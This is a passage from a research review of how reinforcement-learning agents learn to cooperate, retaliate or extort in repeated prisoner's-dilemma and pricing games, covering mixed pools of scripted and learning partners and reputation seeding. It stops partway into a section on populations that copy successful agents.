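Agents trained against tit-for-tat do not usually learn to play tit-for-tat themselves. Barnett and Burden gave their trained agents randomly generated histories and measured how often they chose the move tit-for-tat would have chosen. A perfect copy scores 1, while an agent that always cooperates or always defects scores about 0.5. Agents trained against tit-for-tat scored about 0.5, and many had learned to make the same move every time.

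Learning to always cooperate makes sense here because cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat after any history of play. Even when the learner has just defected and tit-for-tat is about to defect in return, cooperating immediately is worth 57 points at γ = 0.95, while defecting once more before cooperating is worth about 55. The learner never gains by retaliating, so it has no reason to learn to retaliate.

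To teach retaliation, Barnett and Burden wrote a script that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and then defects for the rest of the game. A learner that keeps cooperating after the switch earns 1 point less per round than it would by defecting. Agents trained with this script matched tit-for-tat on up to 85% of the sampled histories. Similar settings again produced very different results. The PPO agent most similar to tit-for-tat had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.96, but the agent trained at 0.0003 and 0.95 didn't resemble tit-for-tat at all.

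They then tested whether these habits lasted by letting pairs of pretrained agents learn from each other, using one setting for each algorithm. Deep Q-networks that had learned to cooperate with plain tit-for-tat switched to constant defection almost immediately, as one would expect of learners paired with unconditional cooperators. Pretraining with the switching script slowed the decline in cooperation, but these networks still defected more often than they cooperated.

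PPO agents pretrained with the switching script ended up cooperating in about 90% of sampled histories, the best result in this experiment. But they had lost most of their similarity to tit-for-tat, so each could have earned more by defecting against the other. Their cooperation may have lasted only because neither learned this in their 200 training iterations together.

### Two ways to help a pair of learners

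Anastassacos and Musolesi tried changing the learning method so that it takes the partner's learning into account. Each agent has a "probe" and a "player". The probes play each other through five updates of their policies, and the player then trains on the reward

R = r₁ + ηr₂ + η²r₃ + η³r₄ + η⁴r₅

where each r is the payoff at a successive stage and η sets how much the later stages count. If a defection earns 5 points but teaches the partner to defect, the low payoffs that follow count against it. The aim is the same as that of the correction by 't Hoen and colleagues, though the method is different. At η = 0 it reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

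Pairs learned to defect when η was below about 0.7 and to cooperate when it was above. If a single defection made the partner defect constantly from the next stage on, cooperation should have been better above about 0.52, where 5 + η + η² + η³ + η⁴ equals 3(1 + η + η² + η³ + η⁴). The higher threshold suggests that partners took more than one stage to change. The new method had little effect on play against scripts. The agents still scored 300 with tit-for-tat and did slightly worse than ordinary Q-learners against Prober and Sneaky.

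Their other approach kept the learners unchanged and added scripted agents to the environment. Two ordinary Q-learners and one or more scripted agents played 20-round matches in random pairs. Adding one tit-for-tat agent raised the learners' rewards considerably, and with two such agents the learners consistently cooperated with each other. If each agent was equally likely to meet any of the others, a learner faced a tit-for-tat agent in two-thirds of its matches when two were present.

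Other scripts worked less well. With a Sneaky agent present, one learner mostly defected while the other cooperated some of the time and earned almost nothing. Adding two tit-for-tat agents reduced the defection, but one learner still took advantage of the other. The learners also failed to cooperate with each other when the script was Punisher, which answers a defection with a spell of defecting, even though a learner trained against Punisher cooperates fully with it. Learners may therefore learn to cooperate with a script without learning to cooperate with each other. Hyper-Q agents kept defecting against each other in this setting too.

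### Training against a library of scripts

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a library of more than 170 scripts. They scored each strategy on its results over whole matches and didn't update it after each move, although they call this reinforcement learning. Most of the strategies came from an evolutionary algorithm that ran for 500 generations, each time keeping the best 10 of 40 candidates and replacing the other 30 with variants of those 10. The remaining strategies came from particle-swarm search, which moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far.

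They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies in matches of 200 rounds and repeated it 50,000 times. The top 11 strategies had all been trained. The best was a lookup table that uses the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points a round, compared with 2.857 for the best strategy designed by a person.

The top strategies never defected first, retaliated quickly, and cooperated with each other throughout. One trained memory-one strategy is a simple example. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, about half the time after being exploited, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. If it defects while its partner cooperates, it always defects again. It is therefore forgiving at first, but it keeps exploiting a partner that keeps cooperating after it retaliates.

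These strategies won tournaments even though they did not outscore their partners in many matches. The best one did so in about 48 of its 175 matches, compared with about 162 for always-defect. An agent that never defects first rarely finishes ahead of its partner, but it can earn more in total because it gets close to 3 points a round with every partner that reciprocates.

The trained strategies cooperate because of what they were rewarded for and whom they played. When Harper and colleagues instead rewarded strategies for taking over a simulated population, two of the results were "handshake" strategies, which use their opening moves to recognise copies of themselves. One outscored its partner in about 138 matches. Harper and colleagues also suggest that training for total points didn't produce extortion partly because several scripts in the library retaliate harshly. This fits the earlier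 calculation that defecting to find unconditional cooperators is rarely worthwhile when the other partners play grim trigger.

Winning such a tournament shows that a strategy does well against this particular library, most of which it faced in training, but not how it would affect a partner that learns. A script that loses to a trained strategy will play the same way in the next match, so the search doesn't penalize strategies for exploiting it.

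Noise also changes the ranking. When each move had a 5% chance of being flipped, the leading lookup table dropped out of the top 15. A handwritten strategy designed to tell accidental moves from intentional ones came first, with 2.573 points a round, followed by two strategies trained with noise. The best strategy trained without noise averaged 2.410.

### Accidental defections

Noise makes reciprocity difficult because retaliating against an accidental defection can start a cycle of retaliation. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent that knows how often moves are flipped and uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether its partner meant to defect. The agent also learns how the partner's intentions depend on the previous round and plans several rounds ahead.

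Mahadew and Shock paired this agent with another learner of the same kind and with tit-for-tat. The table shows how often both players cooperated. The main runs lasted 5,000 rounds, with 30 repetitions. The runs used to choose the settings lasted 1,000 rounds, with only five repetitions.

| Chance of a flipped move | Two learners, 5,000 rounds | Two learners, 1,000 rounds | Learner and tit-for-tat, 1,000 rounds |
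|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 60% | 74% | 63% |
| 15% | 25% | 37% | 38% |

In the main runs at 10% noise, the agent and tit-for-tat both cooperated in 70% of rounds, close to the maximum of about 74% for that pairing. Tit-for-tat lowers the maximum by copying accidental defections. When two learners played each other, both cooperated in 60% of rounds, much further below the 81% they would have reached if they had always intended to cooperate.

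The two learners failed because noise lowered each agent's estimate of how likely its partner was to keep intending to cooperate, not because they mistook accidents for hostility. At all three noise levels, an agent would excuse up to two defections in five rounds. But after 500 rounds, the estimated chance that the partner would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds was 79% at 5% noise, 61% at 10% and 26% at 15%. When this chance falls below half, the agent retaliates. Its partner correctly concludes that the defection was deliberate and retaliates too, which lowers both estimates further. Tit-for-tat keeps no such estimates and returns to cooperation after a single cooperative move that goes through.

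The difference between shorter and longer runs supports this explanation. At 10% noise, cooperation between two learners was lower in the longer runs (60%, compared with 74% in the shorter runs), while cooperation with tit-for-tat was higher (70%, compared with 63%). This is weak evidence, because there were few short runs and the outcomes for two learners varied widely. The advantage of tit-for-tat is that cooperation declines gradually, though it does not stay high. At 20% noise in the shorter runs, both players cooperated in 24% of rounds with tit-for-tat and the average score was 2.28 points a round, compared with 13% and 1.89 points with another learner.

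Two further results show that a fixed partner is not enough for cooperation. An agent that planned only one round ahead almost never cooperated with tit-for-tat, even without noise. When the partner was a scripted Pavlov, any amount of noise led the agent to exploit it by defecting repeatedly. Cooperation collapsed, but the agent's score stayed high because exploiting Pavlov earns about as much as mutual cooperation.

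### Learners against pricing rules

Similar results appear in simulated markets, where cooperation between sellers means keeping prices high. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, simulated two sellers that repeatedly choose among ten prices, from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. The first seller always used Q-learning with a one-period memory. The second used either the same method or a fixed rule, such as charging one step less than the first seller's last price. Online marketplaces offer sellers rules like this.

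| Second seller | Its price | Its profit | First seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 1.79 | 0.320 | About 0.32 |
| Undercutting rule | 1.87 | 0.361 | About 0.31 |
| Price-matching rule | 1.91 | 0.337 | About 0.34 |

The first seller's profits in the two rows with rules follow from the demand formula that Wang and colleagues used.

An undercutting rule works much like tit-for-tat, although it sounds competitive. When the learner raises or cuts its price, the rule does the same in the next period. The learner therefore settled on the monopoly price. Two learners playing each other first drifted towards low prices while both were exploring. They then moved up to medium prices and stayed there, because these earned enough that neither went on to try higher ones.

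In this basic market, nearly all the gain from the undercutting rule goes to the seller using it, although Wang and colleagues say the rule benefits both sellers. Under their formula, the learner earns about 0.312, slightly less than the average of 0.320 when both sellers learn. As with extortion, the learner cooperates fully but gets the smaller share. Both sellers gain under the matching rule.

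Buyers are worse off in every case. By the same formula, 94% of potential customers would buy from one of the sellers at the competitive price, compared with 82% when both sellers learn and 75% with the undercutting rule. Those who still buy pay more. A training partner that makes agents more cooperative can therefore harm people outside the game.

Training took about 350,000 periods with two learners and 40,000 with the undercutting rule. Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter training to the rule's stability, but they made exploration fade almost seven times as fast when the partner was a rule, which could account for much of the difference.

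After training, they forced one seller to cut its price. Two learners responded with several periods of lower prices before returning to the old level, so they had learned to punish. The learner trained with the rule went straight back to the monopoly price, even when the other seller had made the cut. Like Barnett and Burden's agents, it had learned to cooperate with a reciprocator but not to reciprocate.

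Using a simple rule was also more profitable than learning in a more realistic five-seller market, which Wang and colleagues based on shopping data from the Chinese retailer JD.com. A seller facing learners earned about 9% more with the rule. However, they report in a 2025 revision that a learner and a rule can fall into price cycles when the products are very similar. In these cycles, sellers typically undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price.

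## Mixed pools of scripted and learning partners

Learners trained only with tit-for-tat have no reason to learn to retaliate, so they can easily exploit each other. Weis and colleagues tested a mixed pool of scripts and learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their work is the main evidence that such a pool can lead the learners to cooperate with each other.

### Half scripts, half learners

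Each game lasted 100 rounds. A player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. At these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2, so over a long game a player averages

2 × (partner's cooperation rate) − (own cooperation rate)

points a round.

None of the three conditions discussed earlier for cooperation between Q-learners holds at these payoffs. Although Weis and colleagues used different algorithms, their learners would probably defect against each other without outside help.

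Each learner was a small recurrent neural network that could base its moves on the whole game so far. It played half its games against another learner and half against a random memory-one script, and was not told which it was facing. Weis and colleagues ran the experiment with two algorithms. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, the network estimates how much reward it will get from the current point onwards, and training makes moves that lead to more than the estimate more likely.

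The other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement, is their own. Its network learns to predict how games unfold, including both players' moves and the agent's payoffs. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the return Q from each action. It then picks action a with a probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is the network's prediction of how likely the agent is to choose a, and β, set at 0.01, controls how strongly the estimated returns shift that choice. After every 20,000 games, a fresh network trains on all the games so far, which makes the improved behaviour the new prediction. The cycle repeats 30 times. The first network learns from 200,000 games between random scripts.

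Weis and colleagues ran each condition with 10 random seeds. With both algorithms, learners in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other. Learners that trained only with other learners ended up in mutual defection, as did learners in a mixed pool when they received information about their partner's identity at the start of each game.

Removing the scripts is a cleaner test for A2C than for Predictive Policy Improvement, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the latter's initial games between scripts with games of random moves. A2C had no initial games to replace, and its learners still defected without scripts, so the initial data can't explain the whole difference. Training with one script, or with a varied set of frozen learners, would help show whether the scripts' stability or their variety matters more.

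The A2C result may also hold only for some settings. Weis and colleagues searched over learning rates and other A2C settings for each experiment and reported the best-performing ones. Barnett and Burden's learners switched between cooperation and defection after small changes to such settings.

Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, Predictive Policy Improvement has stable points, where further training no longer improves the network's predictions. The proofs don't show that these points are cooperative. Two agents that always defect, and correctly predict that both will keep defecting, are at a stable point.

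### What random scripts reward

On average, the scripts reward defection, so it is unlikely that the learners pick up a habit of cooperating from the scripts and carry it over to each other.

Suppose the learner always cooperates. Let q₁ be the script's probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation, and q₃ its probability of cooperating after it defected and the learner cooperated. The script starts cooperating again with probability q₃ and stops with probability 1 − q₁, so in the long run it cooperates in a share

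q₃ / (q₃ + 1 − q₁)

of rounds. Both q₁ and q₃ are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which means that starting and stopping are equally likely to be the faster of the two. The script therefore cooperates half the time on average. The same argument applies to the other two probabilities if the learner always defects. Always defecting thus earns 2 × ½ − 0 = 1 point a round on average, while always cooperating earns 2 × ½ − 1 = 0.

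Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses a related symmetry that also gives the result for tit-for-tat. Swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" for both players leaves a pool of uniformly random scripts unchanged. It also leaves tit-for-tat unchanged after the first move, since tit-for-tat still copies its partner. Both sides therefore cooperate half the time on average, which earns tit-for-tat ½ point a round.

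Few individual scripts favour cooperation either. The distribution of these long-run shares implies that always cooperating beats always defecting against only about 7% of random scripts. A learner that picked the better of these two strategies for each script would average 1.02 points a round, barely more than by always defecting.

A learner can earn much more by responding to the previous round's outcome than by always making the same move. For example, suppose a script cooperates with probability 0.5 after mutual cooperation, 0.1 after mutual defection, and 0.9 after anything else. Against this script, always cooperating earns 0.29 points a round and always defecting earns 1. A learner that cooperates only after mutual defection earns 1.55, because a single cooperative move usually gets the script cooperating again. Random scripts therefore give a learner good reason to find out how its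 partner responds, but little reason to cooperate steadily.

### From adaptation to mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues propose that the scripts promote cooperation indirectly. To do well with many scripts, a learner has to adapt to its partner during the game. Adapting makes it vulnerable to extortion, because it will cooperate even on bad terms if that is its best reply. When two adaptable players try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately.

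The researchers first trained an agent only with random scripts, then observed it against particular fixed strategies. During each game, it quickly moved to the best reply. Its weights didn't change while it played, so it was adapting from what it had seen earlier in the same game, which is called in-context learning.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 points a round with Predictive Policy Improvement and about 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 1. An extorter can earn up to 1.5 a round from a partner that always cooperates. If it took more, the partner would do better by always defecting.

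These scores are somewhat mixed evidence for extortion. The Predictive Policy Improvement agent took the larger share but earned slightly less than it would have in a fully cooperative game. The A2C agent earned more than that, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues think it may have found a complicated way to exploit weaknesses in that network, rather than a regular extortion strategy.

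Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. With Predictive Policy Improvement, cooperation rose during games, as each agent responded to the other, and over training. With A2C, pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues blame unstable training, though they ran these A2C tests with only five seeds. Another possible reason is that this stage included no scripted partners, so the agents no longer had to stay adaptable. In the full mixed pool, where half the partners were scripted, A2C learners did end up cooperating.

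Games from partway through mixed-pool training fit this account. Learners began by trying to extort their partner, then cooperated more if the partner was another learner, and mostly defected if it turned out to be a script that didn't behave like tit-for-tat.

A simple calculation shows why adaptable partners change what is worth learning. The table gives average payoffs per round against random scripts and against an ideal adaptable partner that finds its best reply almost immediately.

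| Learner's strategy | Random scripts | Ideal adaptable partner | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In an equal mix, tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting, even though it earns less with the scripts. It loses this advantage once scripts make up more than two-thirds of the pool. If there are very few scripts, learners have little reason to become adaptable. The two-thirds threshold is only a rough guide because real learners can treat different partners differently, but it suggests that the proportion of scripts could matter. Weis and colleagues tested only a pool with 50% scripts.

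The same reasoning may explain why identifying the partners led to defection. A learner that knows a script's probabilities can choose its best reply without observing the script first. It can also treat scripts and other learners as separate cases, so its experience with scripts need not affect how it plays with other learners. Training between learners then resembles training without any scripts.

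A useful experiment would tell learners whether their partner is a script, but not how the script will behave. They would still have to adapt to scripts, but could treat other learners differently. If learners then cooperated with each other, that would indicate that the need to adapt matters more than not knowing the partner's type.

Labels may also do harm for another reason. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) examined agents that choose whom to play with, and likewise found that knowing opponents' identities hindered cooperation. The paper's explanation is that identities make defection easier to learn. An agent can benefit from learning to defect against one known opponent, whereas a cooperative agent has to learn how to avoid exploitation by many. Agents relied less on identity when they could see the last 5 or 10 moves. Labels might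 therefore have changed how quickly Weis and colleagues' learners picked up defection, as well as removing the need to adapt.

### Learning-aware agents among ordinary learners

The idea that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation came from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans and colleagues), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It used the same payoffs but a different mixed pool, made up of ordinary learners and "learning-aware" agents. Learning-aware agents play many games in a row with the same partner and can see how that partner changes from one game to the next.

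In the main experiment, each series had 20 games of 10 rounds each. An ordinary learner remembered only the current game and updated its policy after each one. A learning-aware agent remembered the whole series and tried to maximise its total score, so it could accept a lower payoff early if this taught its partner to cooperate later.

This is difficult to learn because the ordinary learner updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel. If there are B games in the batch, one move in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on the update, but the update then affects all B games. Meulemans and colleagues therefore judge each move by

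(rest of the current game) / B + (average over all B games of everything that follows)

and add up the resulting adjustments over the batch. An earlier method, M-FOS, doesn't divide the first term by B and so gives too much weight to immediate payoffs. When they trained the same networks in the same pool with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

Agents trained with the corrected rule learned to extort ordinary learners. They rarely defected early in the series, while the partner was learning to cooperate, and exploited it towards the end. In a simpler version with exact calculations and memory-one policies, the learned policies closely resembled the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had derived. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

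In the mixed pool, learning-aware agents met ordinary learners in 75% of their matches and each other in the rest, with no labels to distinguish the two. They learned to cooperate with each other and extort the ordinary learners. A group of only learning-aware agents ended up defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues explain this by considering an agent that always defects. If its partners also always defect and never learn, it gains nothing by changing. With ordinary learners in the pool, it benefits from sometimes cooperating after its partner has cooperated, because the partner then learns to cooperate more. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't one either, since an agent can teach ordinary learners faster by departing slightly from it. But agents that started with tit-for-tat and made this change still cooperated fully with each other.

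The ordinary learners in this pool change their policies in response to their partner, so extorting them teaches an agent directly how to influence others. Weis and colleagues' scripts never learn, and in their account the scripts matter because they keep the learners adaptable. The two experiments therefore don't show that scripts and ordinary learners are interchangeable in a mixed pool.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a larger game called CleanUp-lite. Two players collect apples on a small grid, but apples grow more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. Cleaning takes time, so each player would rather leave it to the other. Players can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps. After training in a pool with 75% ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents earned more when playing each other than agents trained with M-FOS did. They also shared the cleaning more evenly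 and zapped less. However, the ordinary learners started as copies of the learning-aware agents, because learning from scratch would have taken too long.

Mutual extortion doesn't always lead to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues examined LOLA, an older method in which each agent simulates its partner's upcoming learning steps and takes them into account. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few steps, but when they simulated 20, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. Performance improved when the agents also learned in the ordinary way from the partner's current policy. Extorters may therefore cooperate only if they learn from their partner's actual responses as well as simulated ones.

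### Attempts to reproduce and extend the results

The closest thing to an independent replication is Lee, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, which rebuilt the earlier, learning-aware method from its published description because no code was available. The rebuilt version learned to extort ordinary learners faster than the original. But it failed to reproduce cooperation in the mixed pool, scoring 0.035 on a test with a pass mark of 0.5. A second attempt with the original number of optimisation steps also failed.

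This failure doesn't refute the original result, because a reconstruction can miss important details. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce two other methods in the same field. Still, the failure suggests that cooperation in a mixed pool is harder to obtain than extortion of ordinary learners. Lee and colleagues did not test Weis and colleagues' pool of scripts.

In their tournament, two versions of M-FOS that had both been trained to exploit ordinary learners averaged 1.05 and 1.04 points a round against each other, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. So extorters don't necessarily cooperate when they first meet. In the experiments where extorters did cooperate, they had continued training with each other.

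Lee and colleagues also trained their own agent in a mixed pool. Initially, 40% of its partners were copies of itself, 40% were ordinary learners, 10% were scripts that almost always cooperate, and 10% were scripts that almost always defect. They later added tit-for-tat and other scripts, along with opponents trained to exploit the agent. By the end of a series of 50 matches, ordinary learners cooperated with the agent in 93% of rounds, while it cooperated in only 16%. But when two copies of the agent played each other, both cooperated in 93% of rounds over the whole series.

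This looks much like the pattern Meulemans and colleagues found, but the cooperation between copies has a simpler explanation. During training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both players' payoffs, which rewards cooperation directly. A variant that trained only with copies of itself also reached full cooperation, so the other partners weren't necessary for this.

Lee and colleagues tried a similar pool in the grid game Coins, with one script that heads for the nearest coin and another that collects only its own colour. The agent learned essentially like an ordinary reinforcement learner and didn't influence its partner's learning. Two copies of the agent averaged only 0.014 points a step, about what players earn by picking up coins of both colours indiscriminately. Lee and colleagues think their method was too restrictive for this game, since it could only change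 the size or direction of ordinary learning steps. The result is therefore weak evidence against mixed pools, but it leaves CleanUp-lite as the main evidence for them in larger games.

The effect of the distribution of scripts also remains untested. When response probabilities are drawn uniformly, clear reciprocators are very rare, with only one script in 625 having all four probabilities within 0.2 of tit-for-tat's. If every probability were close to 0 or 1 instead, one script in 16 would respond almost exactly like tit-for-tat. Always defecting would still earn more on average than always cooperating, but learners would gain more from recognising reciprocators.

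Evolutionary simulations provide some evidence that this choice can matter. Nowak studied populations in which players copy successful strategies and sometimes switch to a random one. When he drew the random memory-one strategies uniformly, populations fell short of the maximum payoff in many games. Populations did much better when 40% to 80% of the strategies' probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but worse again when all of them were. Copying successful players is very different from reinforcement learning, so these results don't show which scripts would work best in a training pool, but they make it risky to assume that all varied sets of scripts would have the same effect.

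### Advice to developers

Meulemans, who also worked on the experiment with scripts, has recommended mixed pools to companies building systems of AI agents. He told VentureBeat that these companies could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used for language models. The article suggests varying the partners' system prompts, fine-tuned weights or underlying policies.

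These suggestions go well beyond the experiment. Weis and colleagues trained small networks that chose between two moves, not a language-model agent as VentureBeat describes. They didn't use GRPO or vary any prompts. Changing the prompt may produce much less variety than drawing scripts at random, since copies of one model can behave similarly under different instructions. A language model may already be able to adapt to its partner, in which case scripts might add little. It may also start with a tendency to cooperate that the small networks didn't have.

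The article also reports that agents did better without information about their opponents, but this held for learners playing each other in one game and doesn't show that developers should generally hide agents' identities. The training also wouldn't necessarily produce agents that cooperate with everyone. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' learners mostly defected against scripts that didn't reciprocate.

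## Populations with a minority of fixed agents

Seeding means placing a minority of fixed agents in a population of learners to steer what they learn. The random scripts in Weis and colleagues' mixed pool rewarded defection on average, and seem to have helped only by keeping the learners adaptable. Seeds usually work more directly, because they all follow one rule, which the designer chooses so that learners get more reward by cooperating with them than by defecting.

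### How many seeds make cooperation worthwhile

Wolfe and Plotkin showed that cooperating with a single partner is worthwhile only if that partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. If agents meet at random, a share s of them reciprocates, and the rest always defect, then s takes the place of the partner's reciprocity, and cooperating is worthwhile if s is greater than c/b. The threshold is 20% if the benefit is five times the cost, and 50% if it is twice the cost.

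Cooperation should rise suddenly once the share of reciprocators crosses the threshold. Learners have no incentive to stop defecting below the threshold, but above it some begin to reciprocate, which increases the share of reciprocators and further raises the other learners' reward for cooperating.

A reciprocator has to know how its partner has behaved. If partners change every round, two agents have often never met, but a public reputation can show how each has behaved with others. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. Each agent is labelled good or bad, and a social norm determines its new label after every encounter. The table shows the label an agent gets under five norms, depending on what it did and on its partner's label.

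| Norm | Cooperated with good | Cooperated with bad | Defected against good | Defected against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Always bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

### Ten Q-learners with public reputations

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten Q-learners that met in random pairs, with 200 encounters per episode. In the main experiments, the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. A central authority applied stern judging with an error rate of 0.1%.

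Without seed agents, the learners defected, and stern judging worked no better than a norm that labels everyone bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only 40%. Evolutionary models had predicted 70% to 75% for a group of this size when the benefit was five times the cost. Stern judging makes universal cooperation stable once it exists, but universal defection is also stable, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it.

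The seeds cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. When they made up about 20% of the population, or two agents in ten, cooperation rose suddenly and became reliable. This roughly matches the simple calculation. A learner that cooperates with a good partner has a good reputation in its next encounter, which is with a seed with probability 2/9. At a discount factor of 0.99, that reputation is worth 0.99 × 5 × 2/9, or 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it gives up by cooperating. With one seed, the reputation is worth only 0.55.

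Anastassacos and colleagues found the same 20% threshold in populations of other sizes. But they tested seeded agents only at a benefit-to-cost ratio of five, so the threshold can't be assumed to hold at other ratios. The calculation implies that a lower ratio would require more seeded agents.

The learners mostly ended up following stern judging, the fixed agents' rule. Under this rule, agents benefit from retaliating because cooperating with a partner with a bad reputation gives them a bad reputation too. Agents trained with tit-for-tat partners had no reason to learn to retaliate.

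Seeds did not produce this effect under the norm that labels everyone bad. These seeds cooperate only with partners labeled good, so under that norm they almost always defect. The comparison shows that they need informative reputations, but it leaves open how seeds that cooperate unconditionally would have done.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried an introspective reward, which combines an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get from playing against itself. Without seeds, this reward produced at most 75% cooperation. Some learners had adopted the reverse of the seeds' rule, cooperating with bad partners and defecting against good ones. A whole population of such agents would cooperate fully under stern judging, with everyone labelled bad, but the two rules conflict when agents using different ones interact. Making 5% of the population seeds was enough to settle which label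 meant what and, together with the introspective reward, gave at least 90% cooperation.

In the hardest version, a randomly chosen third agent, rather than a central authority, judged both players after each encounter, so agents had to learn how to assign reputations as well as how to use them. They received no reward for judging. Even when seeds made up 50% of the population, the learners cooperated only about 30% of the time.

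Learners quickly settled into defecting, and their judgements were a poor guide to who deserved cooperation, so the seeds had no reliable information to act on. A shortage of reciprocators can't have been the problem, since 50% is far above the threshold. Adding the introspective reward raised cooperation to 80%. In about three-quarters of cases, the agents then settled on image scoring, which is simpler than stern judging because it depends only on what the judged agent did. The weight on introspection in this experiment is uncertain, because the paper's formula and its discussion apply the value 0.6 to different parts of the reward.

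### A gradual rise instead of a threshold

The sudden shift does not appear in every setting. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained ten deep Q-learners on a range of games. Cooperation benefits everyone in some of these games and nobody in others, and the agents saw only a noisy signal of which game they were playing. In one social dilemma from this range, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Under a norm based on stern judging, cooperation rose steadily with the share of seeds:

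| Share of seeds | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 33% | 41% | 64% | 76% | 98% |

The seeds received the same noisy signal, so they sometimes defected against partners they should have rewarded. This weakens the incentive to cooperate and could explain why there was no jump. The figures may also include the seeds' own moves, because Orzan and colleagues averaged over whichever pair was playing.

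Learners with reputations cooperated in this dilemma without any seeds when agents could see exactly which game they were in. Orzan and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to a smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their deep Q-learners cooperated 78% of the time even without reputations, possibly because habits carried over from the games where cooperation always gives the higher payoff. The number of seeds a population needs therefore depends on what else the learners train on.

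Seeds can also increase cooperation where it leaves agents worse off. In a game where two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 4 each, raising the share of seeds from zero to 90% increased cooperation from 22% to 45%. With 90% seeds, adding an introspective reward reduced cooperation to 13%.

### Random matching without seeds

A population of selfish learners can sometimes escape defection without fixed agents. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, simulated 50 learners with memory-one strategies. In each round of training, the learners played a repeated game in pairs, and each adjusted its strategy to raise its own return against that partner. Merrill and McAvoy kept the same pairs throughout training in some populations and reshuffled them after every update in others.

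Fixed pairs in the prisoner's dilemma soon learned to defect and kept defecting. Reshuffled populations also moved towards defection at first, but then became more cooperative and ended with much higher rewards. Reshuffling also gave higher rewards in three other games, including a simplified version of Coins and a game in which a moderate level of cooperation is best for the group. The pattern persisted when learners had to use sampled play to estimate how to improve.

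Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate after a partner's defection. These strategies lose points to exploiters in the short run but give them an incentive to become more cooperative. A fixed pair that has fallen into defection never encounters a forgiving strategy. The evidence comes from tracking the population's strategies over time, but removing the forgiving strategies would test the explanation better.

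Recovery also required a varied population, and became consistent with about ten or more agents. Neural networks were especially sensitive to their initial cooperation probabilities. They recovered reliably if many of these were close to 0 or 1, but often failed if they were drawn uniformly. Among agents that stored their probabilities in a table, however, the most extreme starting distribution gave the worst results, because strategies close to always cooperating or always defecting respond little to learning.

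These results seem to conflict with Wolfe and Plotkin's finding that a population of equally fast learners ends in defection. In their model, each agent updates against the whole population at once. Updating against one random partner gives a much noisier signal, and Wolfe and Plotkin suggest that noise from sampling a few opponents could help a population cooperate, as random noise in the updates did in their simulations.

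The contrast with Anastassacos and colleagues probably has a different cause. Their learners changed partners after every move, so they could reciprocate only through reputations, whereas Merrill and McAvoy's learners played a whole repeated game with each partner. Random matching therefore doesn't always remove the need for seeds. But an experiment on seeding should include a reshuffled population without seeds, because researchers who compare a seeded population only to fixed pairs could mistake an effect of the matching for an effect of the seeds.

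### Populations that copy successful agents

In evolutionary models, such as Nowak's, agents copy higher earners instead of learning from their own rewards. Fixed agents can have a much larger effect in these models because they never copy anyone, but other agents can copy them.

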